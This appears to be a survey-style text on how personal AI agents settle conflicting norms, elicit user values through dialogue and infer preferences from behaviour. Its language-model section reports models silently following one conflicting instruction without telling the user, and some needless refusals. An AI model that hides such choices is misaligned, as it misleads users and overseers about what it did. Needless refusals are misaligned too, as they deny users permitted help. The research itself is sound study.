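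Most of these rules do not settle Paul's case. Neither of his requests is more specific, since one applies at a place and the other at a time, and neither has more authority, since he made both. The rule that the newest request wins, which Kayal and colleagues' app used, does settle it, but the result depends on the order in which he happened to make the requests. When Mary arrives at the park at four, her phone stays silent if Paul added the meeting request last, but interrupts him if he added the park request last.

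Narrowing the scope has the advantage of keeping both norms, but the agent still has to decide which one gets the exception. Paul's rule could equally well become "share at the park, except between 3 and 5" or "do not share between 3 and 5, except at the park". To choose, the agent has to know which of the two norms matters more to him on this occasion.

An agent may also drop a norm permanently or ignore it for a while. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* aims to settle conflicts in advance, under whichever priority rule the designer chooses, so the agent doesn't have to reason about norms while running. This saves computation, but it suits a personal agent less well because the user and relatives can add norms at any time. Dropping the park rule permanently would also leave Paul without a message if Mary arrived at eleven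 in the morning, when nothing conflicts with the rule.

### Resolution by value profile

Kayal and colleagues propose choosing whichever conflicting norm better fits the user's values. Their app needs a profile of how much the user cares about friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility in general, and a profile for each norm of how far it supports those values. People fill in both kinds of profile by resizing the slices of a pie chart, so the five numbers in each profile add up to 1.

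For each value, the model calculates how far each norm's number is from the user's. It predicts that the user will prefer the norm that is closer:

prediction for a value = |privacy norm − user| − |sharing norm − user|.

A positive result favours sharing and a negative one favours privacy. The following table shows an invented example in which the user values safety most.

| Value | User | Sharing norm | Privacy norm | Prediction |
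|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| Privacy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10 |
| Safety | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 |
| Independence | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05 |
| Responsibility | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.00 |

Three values favour sharing, one favours privacy and one is neutral. The distances add up to 0.50 for the sharing norm and 0.70 for the privacy norm, so addition would also favour sharing. Kayal and colleagues instead put the five predictions into a statistical model that estimates how much weight each should have.

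In the privacy row, the values favour the sharing norm even though the privacy norm does far more for privacy, because the privacy norm's 0.40 is further from the user's 0.20 than the sharing norm's 0.10 is. The model penalises a norm for serving a value more strongly than the user's profile weights it. This can badly distort the ranking of norms that serve the user's most important value. A norm that served only safety would have the profile ⟨0, 0, 1, 0, 0⟩ and a total distance of 1.20, so with simple addition the model would rank it below the privacy norm, even for this safety-minded user.

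The agent would avoid the problem if, instead of comparing the numbers, it multiplied each of the user's weights by the norm's number for that value and added the results. The norm that serves only safety would then score 0.40, the sharing norm 0.30 and the privacy norm about 0.21. This resembles the weighted sum that Tielman and colleagues suggested for deriving norms from values.

The pie charts also lose other information. They record only proportions, so a norm that helps safety slightly and one that saves lives look the same if safety is the only value they serve. Slices also cannot be negative, so nobody can record that sharing a location works against privacy.

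### How well values predicted people's choices

To test the model, Kayal and colleagues recruited 400 adults online and asked each of them to play either a parent or an eight-year-old child. They excluded four people who broke the study's quality rules, which left 396. Participants read eight short scenarios and, for each one, wrote a location request and filled in a pie chart. The scenarios came in pairs that should lead to conflicting requests. When two requests did conflict, participants moved a slider to show which they preferred and by how much. In 517 of the 1,584 pairs, participants did not write the two expected requests, which left 1,067 conflicts to analyse.

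Participants preferred the newer commitment in 65.5% of the conflicts, and the obligation over the prohibition in 62.9%. The next table shows how often different statistical models predicted the choice correctly. Every model also included each participant's identity, to account for some people favouring the newer commitment more than others.

| Information in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
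| Order of the commitments | 68.4% |
| Order and value profiles, with the participant's own ratings of the norms | 72.3% |
| Order and value profiles, with average ratings of the norms | 74.4% |
| Order and value profiles, with both sets of ratings | 75.1% |
| Order and norm type (obligation or prohibition) | 77.6% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

Values help predict what people will choose, raising accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points over order alone. Norm type raises it by 9.2 points, and an agent can read the type from the norm without asking anyone. Once the model includes norm type, value profiles add only 0.3 points, or about three of the 1,067 conflicts. The improvement in statistical fit is significant but small. Prediction alone would hardly justify the effort of filling in a pie chart for every new norm.

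Even these three conflicts are doubtful, because Kayal and colleagues describe no test on unseen cases and appear to have scored the models on the conflicts used to fit them. Extra predictors usually improve the fit to existing data whether or not they help with new data. An agent would also know nothing about a new user's leanings, so the fairer starting point is the 65.5% it would get by always choosing the newer norm.

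That figure may be too high, because the label for the newer commitment was always on the right of the slider and the analysis counted neutral answers as choosing the newer commitment. The evidence that people prefer obligations comes from only eight pairs of scenarios, and people may have cared more about those particular obligations.

The experiment does not rule out using values, partly because of how the model measures them. Neither the prediction for privacy nor the one for independence had a significant effect in any of the models, which is surprising in a study of location sharing. One possible reason is that the distance measure treats strong protection of privacy as a mismatch. Another measure might do better, but these results do not show whether it would.

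Participants largely agreed about which values a norm served. Average ratings across participants predicted each person's choices at least as well as that person's own ratings did. An agent might therefore learn from other users which values a norm serves, and ask its own user only about general priorities. However, participants' answers about their priorities, especially privacy, were less consistent between the start and end of the session.

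### Norms set by other people

In every conflict in the experiment, one participant had written both norms and then chose between them. Kayal and colleagues chose this set-up because people create norms to promote their own values, which makes the link between values and choices most direct. A debtor's choice is more complicated. Mary might consider what she wants, what she thinks her father wants, and whether she has to obey him. If her father and mother had each made one of the requests, she might also consider whose request should take priority. The results therefore concern Paul's preferences, but Mary's agent would need to know hers.

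People also disagree about who may set a norm. In Kayal and colleagues' app, a request becomes binding only when the debtor accepts it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues instead let other people change an agent's norms if they have "appropriate rights", but leave open how anyone acquires these. Requiring consent protects an adult from a controlling partner, but it is less useful to an eight-year-old, who can hardly refuse a parent, or to someone with advanced dementia, who may not understand the request. Rights would work in these cases, but someone has to grant and revoke them. The rule that the higher authority wins can be applied only once it is settled who may set norms.

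Some conflicts involve people who have no part in the agent's set-up. *Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that decides whether Alice's phone should ring. Alice owes it to her friend Bob to answer his calls, and to her coworkers, Charlie and Dave, to keep her phone silent in meetings. When Bob calls during a meeting, the agent cannot honour both commitments. Each norm in Arnor records who owes what to whom and under what circumstances, so it includes the other person, unlike the norms that an agent derives from one user's values.

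Arnor settles such conflicts with preferences that depend on context. During a meeting, for example, Alice's duty to her coworkers may come before her duty to a caller. But if the caller, Bob, has had a car accident, his agent tells hers that the call is urgent, and her phone rings aloud. Her agent then explains the reason to her coworkers, Charlie and Dave, who might otherwise resent the interruption. The agent can also learn from their reactions, such as a scowl or a smile.

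Ajmeri and colleagues evaluated Arnor mainly as a tool for programmers. Thirty participants in a graduate course built phone agents, some with Arnor and some with an older method. Those using Arnor spent 13.3 hours on average and the others 17.7, with no significant difference in design quality. In simulations, both groups' agents complied with norms about equally often, and agents built with Arnor drew fewer negative reactions in three of the four scenarios. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that the agents mostly reflected the programmers' own attitudes to privacy, which means Alice's agent would resolve her conflicts largely as its programmer would.

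A later method replaces these built-in preferences with the values of everyone involved. *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing* (Ajmeri, 2019) describes agents that consider how each action would promote or harm values such as pleasure, privacy, recognition and security for each person concerned. They do this especially when norms conflict or when people rank their values differently. The agents then rank the actions with VIKOR, a mathematical method that seeks a compromise between the total benefit to a group and the loss to the person who fares worst. In simulations based on a user survey, the agents' choices were fair and gave the simulated people a good experience overall.

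Being fair to everyone is a different aim from supporting one user. If the sister who wants to talk on Tuesday evenings is lonely, an agent that weighs both women's values might reasonably cancel the owner's swim. The owner may agree, but she did not set up an agent to make that sacrifice for her. It seems safer for the agent to propose such a compromise, and to act on its own only when the stakes are low or there is no time to ask, such as when the phone is ringing.

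### Language-model agents and conflicting instructions

Many current assistants run on large language models, and their written notes on a user don't require them to compare a new request with an old rule. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on whether they make this comparison anyway.

Language models are fairly good at finding contradictions when asked to look for them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with incompatible requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 87.3%, a measure that combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. But when the models only had to do the task, they mostly didn't mention the conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned it most often, in 45% of cases, usually with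 a question about which requirement to follow. GPT-4o did the task without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts, satisfying some requirements and ignoring others.

The same gap appears when the conflict concerns values and attitudes. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked directly, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of answers, but stated it openly in only 22% of answers to ordinary questions. In 45% of answers they followed one role and dropped the other. Even among answers that looked like compromises, 35% leaned to one side. A user would have no way of knowing that the model had chosen for them.

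In both studies the conflicting instructions appeared together in one prompt. A personal agent has the harder task of connecting today's request with something it learned weeks ago. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an assistant that correctly stored a user's peanut allergy from an email it had helped to polish, then failed to consider the allergy when recommending a Thai dish in a later session. Even the best systems in the study acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered.

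*P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari et al., 2026) comes closest to testing the conflicts discussed here. It contains 100 fictional people, each with months of messages and calendar entries, and tests how models respond to requests that might conflict with the person's constraints. In one example, a user says they feel fine this week and asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. The model has to work out from the records what the pill is for, then decide whether to comply, warn, ask, suggest something else or refuse.

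The five models scored between 36% and 64% on 1,463 such requests. They answered fewer than 5% of the cases fully correctly in all three attempts, so a user who repeated a question could easily get a different quality of answer. The most common failure was not recognising the constraint properly, which accounted for 38% of failures, while needless refusals accounted for 14%. Four of the five were low-cost models, and stronger ones were available when the benchmark appeared in October 2026. The constraints were also only implicit in the records, so an agent with an explicit rule such as "never skip the blood pressure tablets" would have an easier task.

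Some conflicts have no correct answer until the user supplies more information. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 such cases. In some, a preference depends on context that the request leaves out. In others, two sources disagree, as when a written policy forbids something but a colleague has promised an exception. In a third group, the user repeatedly starts and abandons a habit, such as swimming. The models tested were better at describing these conflicts than at acting on them, and every model was weakest at asking a useful question.

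Fixed rules did not solve the problem either. Choosing the newest entry always produces a definite answer, even for someone whose behaviour has changed back and forth for a year. Choosing whatever most of the memories support led to a tie in 28% of the cases that depended on context. Yang and colleagues had better results when the model decided how to handle the conflict before writing its reply. It could, for instance, ask the user, check a source or suggest an easily reversible trial. Deciding first helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o but made little overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

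The memory system may also lose part of the conflict before it reaches the model. When Yang and colleagues ran the same cases through four memory systems, the systems preserved the complete conflict in 46% to 92% of cases. A system might keep a promised exception but lose the policy it contradicts, and the model would then give confident advice based on the exception alone.

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent checks a new norm from a relative before adopting it. A designer could avoid relying on the model to detect conflicts by having it translate each new norm into a debtor, an action, a third party and a condition. Ordinary software would then compare the new norm with every stored norm and run the achievability test, whether or not the model had flagged a problem. Translation errors would still cause missed conflicts, so the agent would have to show people its interpretation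 of a norm before storing it.

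## Asking the user: dialogues that build and repair the model

Chen and colleagues propose alignment dialogues, in which an agent builds its user model mainly by talking with the user, both when they start using it and whenever its support no longer suits them.

The proposal competes with inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers what a person wants from what the person does. Behavioural data show only the past and present, and they rarely contain reasons. A fitness watch can record that a user turned back halfway through a run, but not why. The user can explain in one sentence whether the cause was rain, a sore knee or a promise to be home for dinner.

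Questions also inform the user. If a navigation app asks how much safety matters on a route, the user learns that the app takes safety into account and can correct it. Chen and colleagues hope this openness will make manipulation harder. They cite Sax's argument that the techniques health apps use to personalise advice can also steer people towards whatever benefits the provider. But a conversation can steer people too, and Chen and colleagues warn that persuasive software could exploit moments when users are emotional.

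### Three kinds of misalignment

Chen and colleagues use three comparisons to describe what has gone wrong between John and his agent, which keeps reminding him of an exercise schedule he is tired of.

| What they compare | The mismatch in John's case |
|---|---|
| The agent's support and what he needs or wants | It reminds him of sessions he no longer wants |
| The user model and his image of himself | The model contains a fixed schedule, but he thinks of himself as wanting variety |
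| His actual and his desired behaviour | He skips sessions although he still wants to exercise |

The agent can see that John skips sessions, but it has to rely on him to say what he wants and how he sees himself. Chen and colleagues therefore focus on whether the support fits, which John can judge directly. They treat this as the broadest of the comparisons, since the support may be wrong because the user model is outdated or because John's behaviour differs from his wishes.

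An agent's support can also suit the user by accident. In another of their scenarios, the agent suggests cycling to work because it is healthy, and the user agrees because it is good for the environment. Nobody would notice the error until the agent suggested something healthy but bad for the environment, such as driving to a gym.

Misalignment can arise because the agent reasons badly from a correct model, because the model was wrong from the start, or because the circumstances, the user's mood or energy, or what the user wants has changed. If what John wants has changed, the agent needs to make a lasting correction. If he is just tired tonight, it should change the evening's plan but not the schedule.

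### From a skipped session to a changed model

The user can start an alignment dialogue at any time, and the agent can start one at a regular check-in or when the user behaves unexpectedly. They first discuss the support itself, for instance whether to reschedule a session, and the agent may try to persuade the user to go ahead with the session. The conversation can often end there. If it doesn't, the agent can ask about the user's motives and values, and then either change the user model or drop the subject.

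John says he doesn't like the schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation to exercise, and he replies that he just wants more variety. When the agent asks what he would like to include, he requests swimming and a more random choice of activities.

John's answer to the question about motivation determines which part of the model has to change. If he had said yes, the agent would have had to reconsider the goal itself. Because he says no, it can keep the goal, add swimming and replace the fixed timetable. An alignment dialogue is thus a way to find out what has to change, which Wolff and colleagues' framework assumes is already known.

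### Feeling judged

In *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) explored how people would react to such questions. They showed written dialogues to 13 adults (average age 26) in two online focus groups. Participants imagined being John in six scenarios, including bad weather, a low mood and a birthday party. In some versions the agent asked only for the immediate reason, such as "because it's raining", while in others it kept asking until the answers led to a value such as comfort.

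According to Chen, most participants disliked the deeper questioning, finding it annoying or beside the point even when they understood its purpose. When the agent acknowledged the value behind a lapse, they found it sarcastic or passive-aggressive. One participant said that a dialogue weighing health against comfort "just gives me guilt". Another objected to the term "cheat meal" because it implies that the user is doing something wrong. Participants also found it strange when the agent asked whether a lapse was a one-off, although the agent needs the answer to decide whether to update the model.

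Participants preferred the agent to suggest an alternative rather than simply accept every lapse. Chen and colleagues advise that the agent respond with empathy, offer other ways of reaching the goal and explain its advice. They also recommend adapting its style, since one participant pointed out that some people might want a tough trainer and others a very empathetic one. But they doubt that good wording can remove all unpleasant feelings, because part of a support agent's job is to raise things the user has failed to do.

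The study can't show how common these reactions are, because its participants were thirteen young adults reading scripts about a fictional man. But the groups did show that questions intended to help the agent understand people could make them feel judged, a risk that a designer might easily have missed.

### Open questions, focused questions and multiple choice

Chen's 2026 thesis follows up with an experiment on 234 people recruited online. Each participant named a health goal and three situations in which it might be hard to keep to it. A chatbot then discussed one of these situations, chosen at random, in one of three ways:

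- With open questions, it asked which factors influenced the person's choice, why this was important, what feeling it gave them, and why.
- With focused questions, it explained that it would ask about social aspects, the context and personal values, and then asked one question about each. Participants answered in their own words.
- With multiple choice, it asked the same three questions but offered lists of answers.

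The chatbot then summarised what it had learned, and participants rated the summary, the conversation and their own feelings. The table shows the mean scores. Authentic pride is pride that comes with a sense of accomplishment.

| Measure | Open | Focused | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the reasons (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy of the reasons (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
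| Experience of the dialogue (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Authentic pride (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |

Chen describes a tension between completeness and ease of use. Multiple choice produced significantly less complete summaries than focused questions, and open questions led to a worse experience and less authentic pride. But summaries from focused questions seemed as complete as those from open questions, and people liked the focused conversation about as much as the multiple-choice one. An agent can therefore avoid much of the tension by saying what information it needs and letting people answer freely.

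This may not hold for people with less education. Participants with a degree rated the experience at 4.02 with open questions and 4.42 with focused ones. The 41 people in these two groups who had only finished high school rated it at 4.43 with open questions and 4.25 with focused ones. Chen suggests that they may find focused questions harder to interpret, though the groups are too small to draw a firm conclusion.

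Guilt and shame did not differ significantly between the three ways of asking. The best predictor of both was how prone a person was to shame in general. Chen measured these emotions only after the dialogue and had no group that skipped it, so the experiment cannot show whether answering questions made people feel guilty. It does suggest that the word "values" is not the main problem, since the focused chatbot used it openly, although that chatbot had first explained what it meant by the term. In the focus groups' dialogues, the agent inferred John's values from his behaviour and then presented them to him, so people may mind an agent's interpretation of them more than its questions.

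### What the answers contained

Chen also found that, with open questions, 83% of the answers to the first question added something new, but only 27% of the answers to the fourth did. Participants may have run out of reasons, grown tired or found the last "why" unclear. About 15% of the answers to open questions explained why the person had set the goal rather than why they might fail to pursue it.

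Values were hard to obtain by either method. The focused question about values drew new information in 51% of cases, and 30% of those answers mentioned a value, so it revealed a new value about 15% of the time. Asking why something was important did so about 14% of the time. Direct questions worked better for social circumstances, drawing new information about them in about 39% of answers, compared with about 5% for the first open question.

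Multiple-choice questions always produce a value from the list, but people may tick options that make little sense. One participant who wanted to go to the gym but was ill gave "contact frequency" as a reason for not going. Participants who wrote freely also mentioned things outside Chen's three categories, including obligations, beliefs, health problems and expected consequences. An agent that asked only about values and context would have no place to store these.

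Chen recommends starting with the obstacles people face, then their priorities and the outcomes they expect, and finally their values. In the experiment, values did tend to come up after people had talked about obligations or other people. But this pattern is based on very small numbers, so the order is best treated as a suggestion.

### Misunderstandings that end up in the model

Even when a user is willing to answer, the agent can record the answer wrongly. Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents* with visually impaired people, who differ greatly in how they find their way. Some, for instance, will cross a street only at traffic lights. The agent asked about journeys, their parts and the values they affect, and tried to build a tree of actions and values from the answers, much like the tree from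 which Tielman and colleagues derive norms.

Seven people took part in the first study, which was in Czech. An experimenter typed in what they said, so speech recognition could not cause errors. The agent's request for "concretizations" of an action, meaning more specific ways of doing it, still confused many participants. One participant's answer listed a friend's presence as a value that swimming promotes, when the participant probably meant that a friend's presence makes swimming better. Other participants named something negative, such as fear, as a value. An agent that took these answers literally could conclude the opposite of what the user meant.

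Berka and colleagues simplified the model for a second study with eight people. The agent now asked about "routes", used a fixed number of levels and offered seven values: comfort, health, independence, safety, socialising, time management and wealth. It also asked participants to rate the importance of each value from 1 to 10, which would supply the personal priorities that Tielman and colleagues' method lacks. Participants completed a tutorial first. The mean score on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100 rose from 38.2 (poor) to 59.7 (marginally acceptable).

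The second study was in English, a foreign language for the participants, and used automatic speech recognition. This introduced new errors. The software transcribed "on foot" as "on food", and some users confirmed the mistake, so it entered the model. They either didn't notice it or didn't want to bother correcting the agent. Asking for confirmation is thus an imperfect safeguard, and the repeated checks were probably why the conversation in the first study felt slow and annoying.

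Berka and colleagues sort the misunderstandings into four levels. Users may misunderstand the model's structure, its concepts, or how to answer, and the system may misinterpret their words. A problem at one level often causes another at the next. For example, a user who does not know that an action can promote one value and harm another may give an answer that the software cannot process. Better speech recognition would reduce transcription errors, but it would not help a user who has misunderstood what "value" means in the model.

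Simplifying the model also limits what it can express. Someone who chooses a route for a reason outside the seven values has to pick the nearest value or none. Berka and colleagues accept this and recommend restricting the model to what each application needs. That is reasonable for navigation but more difficult for a personal agent that is supposed to help with exercise, family and work at once.

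### Turning answers into a knowledge graph

Chen's prototype shows how software could store and use the answers. The system asks the user for reasons, circumstances and values in a scripted dialogue. A separate component converts each reply into triples, short statements that link two things by a relation. John's request might become "John – prefers – swimming". The system adds the triples to a knowledge graph of the user, which also holds health data such as weight and blood sugar, and updates the graph as the conversation continues.

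A second graph contains general medical knowledge about diabetes care. The reasoning component looks for an action that both graphs support. If the medical graph recommends physical activity, the system might suggest the gym to one person and a walk with the family to another. The prototype is a proof of concept that shows the parts can work together. It doesn't show whether the triples preserve what people meant, and Berka and colleagues' results give reason to test that carefully.

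### Passing the answers to doctors and coaches

People other than the user may also read the model. Chen discussed this possibility with five health experts, two of whom also worked part-time as healthcare professionals. They looked at a storyboard about a man with type 2 diabetes who stops exercising while his family is visiting. His agent finds out why, recognises a similar situation when his grandson's birthday approaches, and tells the doctor's assistant how important his family is to him.

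The experts saw a use for such an agent because doctors typically see these patients only three or four times a year, for about 15 minutes, and seldom get to discussing values. They thought a summary could save time if it contained only what the particular professional needed, which for a family doctor would mainly be information that affects medical decisions. The experts were sceptical about letting the agent suggest treatments, and worried about privacy and rigid scripts that do not follow the natural course of a conversation.

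Chen then tested how to present the information, using 94 members of the public in place of professional coaches. Each participant read about eight invented clients who had missed a health goal. Participants saw the full dialogue, a list of reasons grouped by type, or an interactive circular chart. The table shows the share of correct answers for shorter and longer dialogues.

| Question | Full dialogue | List | Chart |
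|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the client miss the goal? | 96% / 98% | 95% / 90% | 87% / 94% |
| What will the client probably do next time? | 46% / 62% | 49% / 62% | 48% / 59% |

People understood the reasons best from the full dialogue but answered faster with the list. No format made them good at predicting what the client would do, even though the answer followed from the dialogue and the study assumed that everything the clients had said was true and complete.

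### Whether people know their reasons, and how often to ask

Real users may not know why they skipped a session. Chen partly accepts this objection, noting that people who answer general questions about their values may give incomplete or hypothetical replies that do not match their behaviour. Chen proposes asking about a particular situation while it is unfolding. Clinical psychologists do something similar in ecological momentary assessment, which collects reports of behaviour and experience in daily life as they occur. Asking at the time makes the answer depend less on memory, but people can still be mistaken about a decision they made an hour ago.

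Chen's experiment does not show how often this happens. Participants discussed situations they expected to find difficult, not lapses the agent had just observed, and then rated the accuracy of a summary the chatbot had assembled from their answers. A high score means they recognised their account, whether or not it was the true explanation. Chen also points out that little was at stake for them, which may have kept them from revealing deeply held values.

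A related problem is that users may give answers that flatter themselves. Chen and colleagues treat the user as the ultimate source on what the user wants. Suppose the woman who keeps missing her Tuesday swim sincerely tells her agent that work is the obstacle. The user model then matches her image of herself, even if the real reason is that she dreads the changing room. The agent could still test her explanation by moving the swim to a Saturday, when she is free. If she stays at home again, it has good reason to ask again. People who feel judged presumably have more reason to give a respectable excuse, so a tactful agent may also get more accurate answers. Sharing those answers with a doctor could make people answer less accurately.

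Focus group participants' most direct objection was to the effort required, and they often asked why the system didn't just learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues reply that users want an agent that gets things right, asks little and does not track them, but that having all three is difficult, if not impossible. An agent that asks fewer questions has to collect more data or make more mistakes. They present this trade-off as a conjecture that still needs testing.

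People in the focus groups also wanted different things. One preferred the agent to ask about exercise every time, even on days when they were tired, while another wanted it to move the session without asking. A third person would uninstall an agent that kept going after a clear request to stop. An agent could therefore let users set how often it asks, and ask only when the answer would change what it does. Berka and colleagues suggest that software might first draft a user model from behavioural data and then refine it with explicit knowledge. Users would have fewer questions to answer, but the draft would depend on how well the software can infer what matters to them.

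## Inferring values from behaviour and conversation

An agent that infers its user's values does not have to interrupt them with questions. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, argue that constant questions annoy people and produce bad answers. They cite a study of cookie banners in which people ignored the banner 70% of the time and clicked on it for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. In their example, someone in a hurry asks an assistant about the weather, and the weather app asks for access to their contacts. The person agrees, against their real preference, to get the forecast. An agent that stored this answer would have a less accurate user model than one that had never asked.

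Inference can also use far more evidence than a questionnaire. Schwartz's short questionnaire yields 21 answers, while a phone may hold ten years of messages, appointments and purchases. *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation* describes how its author records everything on their own screen, at about a gigabyte an hour, to test how well a model can predict one person. A year of recordings would take up less than 10 terabytes.

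Some of this evidence concerns things people find hard to put into words. Chen's direct questions seldom brought out a new value, but someone's calendar may show which appointments they always keep. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* that a language model trained on a person's own data could make their shifting values explicit and so help them know themselves better.

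### Learning from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning expresses what someone wants as a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. To infer those numbers from behaviour, the agent needs a rule that connects wants to choices. The usual rule, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also use, is

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × Q).

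Q is how good the option is for the person, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option.

Take the woman who asked for swimming reminders and stays on the sofa. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses: either the pool is worth 1 unit more to her than the sofa, or the sofa is worth 1 unit more than the pool. With β = 1, she would choose the sofa on 27% of Tuesdays under the first hypothesis, because 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and on 73% under the second. Since she asked for the reminders, the agent starts out 80% confident that she prefers the pool. After one evening on the sofa, Bayes' rule lowers this to

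(0.8 × 0.27) / (0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73) ≈ 0.60.

The next table shows how the agent's confidence that she prefers the pool falls as she spends more evenings on the sofa, for three values of β.

| β | At the start | One evening | Two evenings | Three evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 78% | 77% | 75% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 35% | 17% |
| 3 | 80% | 17% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Given the same three evenings as evidence, one agent keeps sending reminders and another assigns a probability close to 1 that she never wanted to swim. The agents differ only in β, which designers usually have to assume. The calculation also treats each evening as an independent decision. If a single habit explains all three, they are much weaker evidence than the table suggests.

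An assistance game adds a second player. The user and the agent both act to maximise the same reward, but only the user knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Because the agent is uncertain about the reward, it has a reason to ask, to wait or to let the user correct it. An agent that is 60% confident about the pool would do better to ask than to delete the reminder, as long as answering takes the user little effort.

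### Telling wants from mistakes

In the example, the agent could at least be sure that the woman tends to choose what she prefers. Without that assumption, it could not infer what she wants from how she spends her evenings. If β were −1, she would tend to choose the option she liked less, and a woman who preferred the pool would be on the sofa on 73% of Tuesdays. A woman who preferred the sofa and had a β of 1 would be there equally often, so the agent could not tell the two apart however many Tuesdays it observed.

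A negative β is far-fetched, but it illustrates a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns those wants into actions, biases included. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour the agent has observed.

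Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help when inferring values from behaviour, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Suppose a woman wants to swim but is too tired to go. Her behaviour could also be explained by saying that she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, that she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, or that she wants the opposite of everything she does and always fails. The sensible explanation has to describe both her wish to swim and the tiredness that stops her, so it is probably longer than any of these.

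Economists have met a similar difficulty in some models where people first draw up a shortlist and then choose the best option on it. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (2024) points out that in many such models, an observer cannot identify a person's preferences at all if their choices look perfectly consistent. Someone who watches television every evening may prefer it to going to the pool, or may never think of going.

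The agent therefore needs information or an assumption that does not come from watching the user. Alpay and Alpay (2026) argue in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that an archive of past behaviour cannot settle which action a person prefers, but a declaration, an intervention or a justified restriction on the possible explanations can. The woman's request for reminders is a declaration, and moving the swim to a Saturday is an intervention. A designer who assumes that people choose less well when exhausted adds a restriction.

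Another approach treats a person's errors as one more unknown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game in which the agent is uncertain about both the user's tastes and how limited the user's rationality is. This avoids false confidence in a single value of β, but the agent still needs initial beliefs about which combinations of taste and error are plausible.

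The result is less damaging for a personal agent than it first appears, because the user can talk. People infer what others want every day by relying on shared assumptions and asking when those assumptions fail. But the result does mean that more data cannot repair a bad assumption. If an agent's designers treated every evening on the sofa as weakness of will, the agent would nag a woman who no longer enjoys swimming, and would take her continued absence from the pool as further evidence of weakness.

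### Recent progress on assistance games

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10^400. In this game, a person builds a house in Minecraft, and the agent helps without seeing the plan. An agent trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because it lost points for misplaced blocks. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to search for helpful moves. With a simulated user, it built 27% of the house and reduced the user's building actions from 200 to 158.

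Human players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how well different models predicted real players' actions. A model close to the exp(βQ) rule had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 12.2, while the best model trained to copy human players had an error of 1.9. The most helpful assistants were trained with a model that combined copying with planning. That model's human data came from only 18 building sessions by five people.

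In those sessions, the researchers knew each player's goal because they had given the player the plan, so they could learn how people typically depart from the best way of reaching it. This is a practical way around Armstrong and Mindermann's problem when someone can assign the goal. Nobody can assign a person's values, so an agent would have to assume that people make much the same mistakes about health or friendship as they do in tasks with a known goal.

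Even with the right β, an agent may learn too little about what a person wants by watching them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, only a block at the side helps with the first shape, while a block at the side or on top helps with the second. If the person places a block at the side, the probability the robot assigns to the first shape can rise from b to at most 2b / (1 + b), however rational it assumes the person to be. Starting from 25%, it reaches only 40%, so the robot goes on to build the second shape, and the person has no move that would stop it.

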